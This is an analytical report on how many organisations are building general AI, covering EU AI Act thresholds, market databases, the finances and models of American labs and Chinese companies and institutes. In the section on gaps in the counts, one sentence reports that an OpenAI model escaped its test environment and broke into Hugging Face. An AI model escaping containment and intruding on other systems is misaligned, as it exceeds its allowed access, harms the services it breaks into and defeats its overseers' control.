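The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to threaten public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can contest this. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* estimated that there were 11 such providers worldwide. The same site's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives a range of 5 to 15. The European Commission spoke of "a handful of companies".

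The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. However, the criteria for designating them may not be a priority. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document put the criteria among the rules to be dealt with later.

The European Commission very likely knows more than it has published. It writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. When its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could hardly have done that without a working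 list of those providers.

News reports of those requests mention "more than 30" companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) connects the figure with safety and security measures, and says Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two separate sets of requests. One was about safety and went to developers that the Commission has not named. The other went to the 30-odd companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is right, the figure has little to do with how many companies are at the frontier.

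The code's signatories are also a poor proxy for the legal class. The European Commission lists 21 organisations, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. They include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, even a company with no systemic-risk model may sign the safety chapter. No Chinese company has signed. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), although Epoch puts its Llama 3.1-405B at nearly four times the threshold.

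American state laws use different criteria. California's SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as one with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company such as Safe Superintelligence could train an extremely capable model and still fall outside this definition as long as it sold nothing.

### Market databases

PitchBook's 74 companies differ widely in what they do and how much money they have raised. Javaheri describes AGI research as work towards software that can reason and adapt without being programmed for each task. Yet his rankings include Databricks, which mainly sells tools for storing and analysing company data, and Stability AI, best known for generating images. OpenAI, which had raised $11.3 billion, and Akin, an Australian start-up that had raised $3.6 million, each count as one company.

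A database of venture capital deals also covers large corporations poorly. The brief names Microsoft and Alibaba as investors but does not rank either among the AGI companies. Ten years after Google bought DeepMind, the brief still lists Google DeepMind as "VC backed", with $61.3 million raised.

The largest and worst count comes from StartUs Insights' *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market Report 2025*, which claims that over 520 companies make up the AGI market. It also says they employ "over 45K million individuals", a slip for the 45K it gives further down. Readers can't check the 520, because the report describes only five start-ups and doesn't say what qualifies a company as an AGI company. One of the five, Eureko, makes personalised assistants for businesses. Another, TrueAGI, sells a service built on OpenCog Hyperon, so a careful count would have to decide whether TrueAGI and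 OpenCog Hyperon are separate efforts.

### Gaps in every count

Unreleased models are the most serious gap, because outsiders cannot test or rank a model that they don't know exists. The same goes for secret government programmes. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Act's duties cover a model like OpenAI's. Huxiu sees American states moving to regulate earlier in the process, with Illinois naming development itself as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties there still begin at deployment.

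A company can also offer a highly capable model without appearing in either count, by adapting one that another developer trained. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1-405B gets the benefit of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and Epoch AI does not count adapted versions separately. Preliminary EU guidelines, as summarised by artificialintelligenceact.eu, proposed treating a company as the provider of a new systemic-risk model if the training it added used more than a third of the threshold, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute Meta used to train the original. At the time, the AI Office assumed that few or no companies had done this much additional training.

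The total also depends on whether one counts parent companies, subsidiaries or teams. Epoch's list includes Inflection as a separate developer but has no entry for Microsoft, where much of Inflection's team went.

The compute counts are also increasingly incomplete, because developers of closed models rarely say how much computing they used. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, somebody would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Epoch's benchmark method cannot easily supply the missing figures, because Epoch chose not to use it for "reasoning" models, which do extra computing while they answer, and the leading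 models are now of this type.

### Which count to use

Declared aims are the right basis for studying what developers want or holding them to their promises. Finding unusual approaches that might matter later requires a broad search that includes hobby projects, like the 2020 survey. A regulator planning its staffing needs the number of models more than the number of companies, because each model needs its own evaluation. The EU could have to check hundreds of models by 2028 if the threshold stays where it is. The paperwork is also considerable. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL found 39 public summaries of training data in August 2026 and judged that about 20 more models should have had one.

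An agreement among developers to slow down together would need a different list, one that includes everyone who could overtake the others if they slowed down. Epoch's five developers are a sensible minimum, but none of them is Chinese, so they would have good reason to worry about being overtaken. Adding the three Chinese developers above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025 (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu) makes eight. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would make 11, and they probably belong on the list, since efficient training kept at least two of them below the threshold and the count is now well over a year old. Mistral and NVIDIA are arguable, and would make 13. The agreement would therefore probably need between eight and 13 developers, which is few enough to negotiate together and far fewer than 72 or 520.

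It might also help to include companies that own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not among Epoch's top five developers, but they rent computing to developers. A slowdown would be easier to enforce if they agreed to limit what they rent out.

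## The American companies that say they are building general AI

The five companies that Epoch AI identifies as top developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) describe their goal in different words and have very different finances, but they sell similar models to many of the same customers. Google and the owner of xAI also supply computing power to Anthropic, their rival.

### AGI, "powerful AI" and "super intelligence"

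OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI when they started the laboratory in 2010, although Google DeepMind now states its mission more broadly, as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The companies' product announcements are more practical. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, describes Astra as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects".

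Meta prefers the term "personal superintelligence". The phrase is in the subtitle of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, the April 2026 announcement of the first Muse model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents October's more capable series as "a major leap" towards it. Meta also has an internal Personal Superintelligence Index. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) describes it as a composite of personal and knowledge work, on which Meta's smallest model scored 46.8 and the small models of Anthropic and OpenAI scored about 36 and 37. A high score would show that Meta had built a very useful assistant, but it would be little evidence of superintelligence in the usual sense.

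xAI has changed its name twice in 2026. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. The latest name tells us almost nothing about its goal. On 29 September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Cybernews' *Super intelligence” fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* (2026) explains, and Musk adopted the new usage. Under that usage, even a spam filter is super intelligence. The better evidence of xAI's aim is still Musk's older statement about building a good AGI. Anyone who counts developers by their declared aims will now have to check whether an American company that says "super intelligence" means anything more than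 AI.

Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" instead of "AGI". *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. This is arguably a higher bar than OpenAI's definition of AGI, since a system could outperform most people at most paid work without matching a Nobel laureate.

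### Who controls them

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta runs its laboratory in-house. Alphabet and Meta can both pay for AI out of advertising revenue. SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, backs xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them, so they depend on selling AI and on outside investors.

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation (a company legally required to consider its stated public purpose as well as profit) in an October 2025 restructuring. The restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June but now expects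 to list in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports.

Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it had raised in an IPO, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its seven founders own only about 10% of the company, but Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each can sell or give away 98% of their stock before losing a say in how those votes are cast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, will appoint a majority of the board, according to The Register, as quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

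Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to release models faster therefore could not outvote its founders. The founders of Meta and Alphabet have similar control because their shares carry extra votes. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to invest more, which matters most to a company that needs a lot of money.

### How close the leaders are

First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes may be companies overtaking their own earlier models. Even so, if a developer held back a leading model for two months of extra testing, the model could easily have fallen behind by the time it was released.

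The autumn of 2026 followed the same pattern. Google had gone a long time without a new top-tier model (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) when it showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) calls Google's strongest model, followed on 28 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, a version for verified users in cybersecurity and biomedicine, on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google announced Gemini 4 Neon the next day.

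Neon is a mid-range model, cheaper to run than Carbon, yet Google says it came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with a score of 61. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* adds that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced the seven-week-old Argon. Google had fallen behind but returned to the leading group within two months, though it had surely been working on these models for much longer.

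xAI is further back, by Musk's own account. On 10 November he said that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September. He predicted that the next version, Grok 5, would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). If he is right, xAI will overtake a September model in January or February, roughly four months late. That is probably a minimum for its distance from first place, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 the day before he spoke, and Musk gave no test results to support his forecast.

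Small gaps between models are hard to measure. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming and other computer tasks, Anthropic published scores of 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK notes that Opus 5.5 ran at a higher effort setting, which lets a model compute more before it answers. That could explain some of the difference.

Copying may help keep the developers' models close in capability. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. If so, Anthropic earns money from sales that help its competitors catch up.

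### Money and computing power

Anthropic's prospectus gave the public its first detailed look at the accounts of a frontier developer. The company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), of which $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting adjustment. Investors held notes convertible into Anthropic shares, and as the company's valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record a larger liability to them. The operating loss, which measures how the business itself performed, was $693 million.

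OpenAI's main problem is its operating costs. According to Interfax-Ukraine, it took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash this year, about 80% more than it forecast in February.

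The table compares the two companies, using figures from these sources as well as Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* and AI Central's newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026). Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue projected over a full year. OpenAI's operating loss would be larger if it included the shares the company gives its staff.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
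| Annualised revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (end of October) |
| Operating result, second quarter of 2026 | loss of $10.1 billion | profit of $0.97 billion |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought from private investors) | $1.3 trillion (close of first day's trading) |

Most of the money goes to computing. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. AI Central gives a lower total of $518 billion, apparently because it uses a narrower definition. At least $110 billion of it is due to go to Amazon by 2036 and at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033.

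Meta alone put its 2026 capital spending at $135 billion to $145 billion, although not all of it is for the company's most advanced models. Levin and Maas associated that scale with government efforts like the Manhattan Project.

Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, and SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). xAI's best-known data centre is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The company built the first stage, with 100,000 NVIDIA chips, in about four months in 2024.

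OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, and their suppliers often have other financial interests in them. Alphabet and Microsoft, for example, were among the investors Anthropic lined up for a $26 billion private share sale alongside its listing. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google loses sales but still earns money as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder.

### Smaller developers and other methods

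Microsoft and Amazon matter mainly as suppliers and investors, but both also build general models. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. Amazon has named a division AGI, but it is better known as a backer of Anthropic, in which it had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024.

Former employees of the leading laboratories have founded several start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 to make AI that people can understand and adapt more easily, and she doesn't present it as a race to AGI. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, which announced superintelligence as its goal in 2025. Later that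 year, it raised $2 billion to build open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

A few older projects continue without relying on language models. Pei Wang's NARS is a reasoning program that has to act on incomplete knowledge. It gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which is usually n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence. If NARS has observed four ravens and three were black, its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. With 400 ravens, 300 of them black, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be almost 1. OpenCog Hyperon, Ben Goertzel's project, stores knowledge as a network of symbols that programs can inspect and rewrite, and it can use neural networks as one component among several. Both projects have far less money than the five large developers, and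 their systems are far less capable.

### Reasons to hurry without a foreign rival

Safe Superintelligence's founders argued that their plan would protect the company from short-term commercial pressure. Developers that sell products lack this protection, and most of the pressure on them comes from other American companies.

OpenAI moved quickly to secure investors before Anthropic's listing, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and told them that its annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026. At the end of November it was about $50 billion. OpenAI originally sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because interest was weak. Reports differ on whether it has raised $11 billion or $15 billion of that. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth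 $2 trillion, but by November, after technology shares fell, some were considering $1.1 trillion.

Customers can switch quickly when a better model appears. NTV cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's sales stalled largely because GPT-6.2 attracted less interest than expected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has acknowledged that the company struggled early in 2026 to gain ground in programming agents, where Anthropic's Claude Code was already popular. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods. OpenAI therefore has good reason to release its next model soon, regardless of what Chinese developers are doing.

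Anthropic will owe much of the money in its computing contracts even if demand falls short. Paying half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 would take more than $100 billion a year on average, while its annualised revenue was $81 billion in October. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, even without competition from OpenAI. It could plausibly do so, since it added $10 billion of annualised revenue in October alone.

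Employees also have a financial stake in speed. OpenAI paid its employees $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter, and Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. When a developer falls behind and its shares lose value, its employees' pay effectively falls, and competitors can hire them more easily. But employees who have become rich may also feel free to leave or to object.

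Commercial pressure doesn't always lead towards AGI. In early December Brockman told OpenAI's staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, and NTV reports that managers asked them to favour projects that would soon bring in revenue. This could take people away from research that needs years. xAI had to tighten the limits on Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks for subscribers, because of its running costs. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk called those costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Costs like these encourage developers to make models cheaper, which is a different goal from making them as capable as possible.

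Some motives have little to do with money or foreign rivals. Amodei's father died of a disease that later became curable, and Amodei spoke about this on the day of Anthropic's listing, when he described how AI could speed up medical research. Someone who believes that will think people die with every year of delay. In the same message, he promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and said that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outside shareholders cannot outvote him and his co-founders, but Anthropic will have to pay for its computing even if it has no new model to sell.

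## China's companies and state-backed institutes

Chinese AI companies face much the same commercial pressure as their American rivals but have less money and far fewer advanced chips. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Several publicly funded Chinese institutes are also trying to reach AGI by methods other than large language models.

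### What the companies say they want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is one of the few Chinese executives who talk about AGI as openly as American executives do. He started the company in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. DeepSeek's R1 model set off a $1 trillion fall in share prices in early 2025 by competing with American models at a fraction of their cost. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that when Liang met investors in May 2026, he repeatedly told them he was still pursuing AGI.

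In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu), called AGI "a certainty" and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. This was a much stronger statement than his earlier remark about coming closer to AGI. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it profits from high expectations of AI whether or not it builds AGI itself.

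| Company | Stated aim | Ownership | Recent model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI | Private; Liang holds 67.4% | V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | Open |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | Listed | Qwen3.8-Max (previewed July 2026) | Many open; some of the largest closed |
| ByteDance | Advanced models, with a long-term AGI research programme | Private, with many foreign investors | Doubao series | Mostly closed |
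| Zhipu (Z.ai) | AGI | Listed | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open |
| Moonshot | AGI | Private; Alibaba is an investor | Kimi K3 (July 2026), followed by K3.1 Pro | K3 open |

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has the most popular product of the five, the Doubao chatbot, with about 380 million monthly users. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University. The release history in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* shows that Zhipu has published model weights since August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but opened only a small version of GLM-4, in June 2024.

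Tencent, which owns WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models and is one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors. MiniMax, a listed company, and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, both say they are working towards AGI. Xiaomi, a listed maker of phones and cars, publishes the weights of its MiMo models.

No Chinese company stays ahead of the others for long. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September. That month DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell.

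The Chinese market has more than 1,100 large language models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war. This domestic competition gives Chinese companies a reason to hurry, apart from any rivalry with American developers.

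### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency. One method is the mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each piece of text. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so it needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size.

Another method, quantization, stores each parameter less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half a terabyte at four bits. Moonshot also applies quantization during training so that its model learns to work with the less precise numbers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

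Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese developers have trained competitive models with far less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released nearly six months earlier, scored 150 and took about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Moonshot also had those extra months to learn from others' work.

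Some of the saving may come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Brookings attributes only part of Chinese performance to distillation, since the companies also publish technical reports describing innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

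Most Chinese developers give away their best models and try to earn money from services built around them. Free models spread quickly. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Qwen. But any competitor can run the same model and sell the same service, which helps explain why revenues are low.

### The institutes and their other routes to AGI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the task of building "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with support from the city of Beijing and two national ministries. It works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities, and in 2022 the government made it the host of a national laboratory for general AI.

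The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is closer to the companies. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led that work, also co-founded Zhipu. Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, publishes the open-weight InternLM models. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two of the five Chinese projects in the 2020 survey. Its Institute of Automation works on both language models and brain-inspired AI.

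Brain-inspired AI borrows mechanisms from neuroscience. One example is the spiking neural network, in which each unit adds up its inputs over time and sends a pulse only when the total crosses a threshold, roughly as a nerve cell does. Most units are inactive at any given moment, whereas units in an ordinary neural network pass a number to the next layer at every step, so suitable chips could run a spiking network on much less energy.

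Embodied AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and observing the results. Zhu thinks this is necessary for genuine AGI. BIGAI's slogan for its approach is "small data, big tasks". Language models, by contrast, learn from enormous quantities of existing text.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen topics that might help to overcome the limits of machine learning, including memory, common sense and embodiment. Its researchers searched Chinese and English databases and selected 850 papers by hand. Peking University appeared on 153 of them, the Institute of Automation on 152, Tsinghua on 139 and BIGAI on 39.

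CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards general AI are genuine. The 850 papers show that many capable Chinese scientists work on relevant problems, but are weaker evidence of those scientists' aims. Researchers everywhere study pattern recognition and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and CSET did not run the same search on another country. Only 61 of the papers dealt with AGI itself.

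CSET also attributes 70% of the papers to five Beijing institutions. That figure is probably too high because CSET added up the institutions' separate totals, which would count a paper by authors from both Peking University and BIGAI twice.

The most ambitious embodied project is in Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people in central China. In 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. The following year Peking University opened an institute there with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test policies and monitor crowd movements. Its developers expect the AI to become more general as it learns from life in the city.

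*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that this could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work, but its account of what the simulator can do relies largely on statements by the people building it. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts the Institute of Automation's main language model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it would need about 40 years to do the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. All of Wuhan's computing centres together, at the 30 exaflops projected for 2025, would need a little over six months, but they have many other users. The Wuhan project cannot match the American companies on compute, so it would need a better method to reach AGI.

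BIGAI doesn't meet most of the criteria used to count AGI developers in 2026. It has no known model above 10²⁵ FLOP and sells no language model in Europe, and a database of venture capital deals is unlikely to include a public institute. A list based on declared aims will also omit BIGAI if it covers only companies with well-known models. An earlier CSET study found 20 Chinese organisations with a public focus on AGI, compared with the 2020 survey's five projects. Much of the difference is because CSET searched in Chinese and counted organisations by what they said about themselves.

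### How the state supports and steers the companies

Cities and provinces provide much of the direct support. In 2023 Beijing adopted measures to pool computing power, build open training data and fund research on large models. The measures also named embodied and brain-inspired AI as possible "new paths" to AGI. Anhui province co-hosted a general AI competition that drew more than 300 teams, and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. Several cities also issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's data-centre bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. Vouchers help start-ups train small models but make little difference to the cost of a frontier model.

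State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) that DeepSeek raised in October 2026, up from 2% of its first round a few months earlier. These figures come from Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

China's national AI fund invested only one billion yuan in each of DeepSeek's funding rounds. Most of the state money in the second round came from state-owned companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites registration records that list both telecoms companies but not how much they paid. Both also run large computing centres, so they could become DeepSeek's suppliers as well as its shareholders.

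These investments bring little formal control. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, which suggests that the new investors acquired about 17% of DeepSeek and the state investors among them a little under 5%. But the government can influence a company with a much smaller stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board.

Public bodies are also customers. The social simulator in Wuhan, for example, is meant for city government. Developers that depend on such contracts have good reason to build what officials ask for.

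The government also restricts companies. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect domestic chip makers, according to Brookings. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei chips. But DeepSeek evidently still wants advanced Nvidia chips, since their rising price was one reason it doubled the size of its October funding round.

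Limits on staff travel are less well documented. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The government announced neither measure as a policy.

### Do the companies and the state want the same thing?

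The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that AGI is a top priority of the Communist Party and that the party treats AI research and diffusion as two parts of one strategy. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the China-focused consultancy Sinolytics, points out that the government had not officially made AGI a national goal. Brookings describes a policy focused on using AI in factories, schools and robots, and says most Chinese developers talk about AGI less than American ones do.

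Jamestown's best evidence comes from the local governments of Beijing and Anhui, which attached money and programmes to the term 通用人工智能. But the term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", and subsidies for the latter could go to any company that adapts a language model for hospitals. Jamestown's argument about the central government is harder to test, because if spreading AI through the economy counts as part of an AGI strategy, almost any spending on AI supports the argument.

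The restrictions on H200 imports are better evidence of what the Chinese government expects from AGI. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and a decisive advantage for whoever built it first, would probably let its best developers buy the fastest chips available. The Chinese government accepted some delay to its AI companies to help its chip industry. That would be a sensible choice for a country that wants to be self-sufficient in the long run, including one that expects AGI in the 2030s or later.

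The companies and the state agree more on means than on ends. Both want capable models, more computing power and skilled researchers, but Liang and Wu say they want AGI, while the state's clearest commitments are to technology it controls and to wide use of AI. The two could conflict if a developer wanted to spend scarce chips on a long research project when officials wanted them for industry, or if the government decided a very capable model was too dangerous to give away.

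### How far Chinese models are behind

American developers built every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's more recent figure of four months compares open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It is close to a comparison of the two countries, because the leading open models in that period were Chinese. Including Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max would not have changed the result much, since it scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day.

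For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, and the average gap rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

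Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was five months behind at release.

The open models were also eight points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American developers sometimes hold back their best models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines, because models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores.

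Two other estimates cover only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures can't be combined into a trend, and neither test covers mathematics or scientific research.

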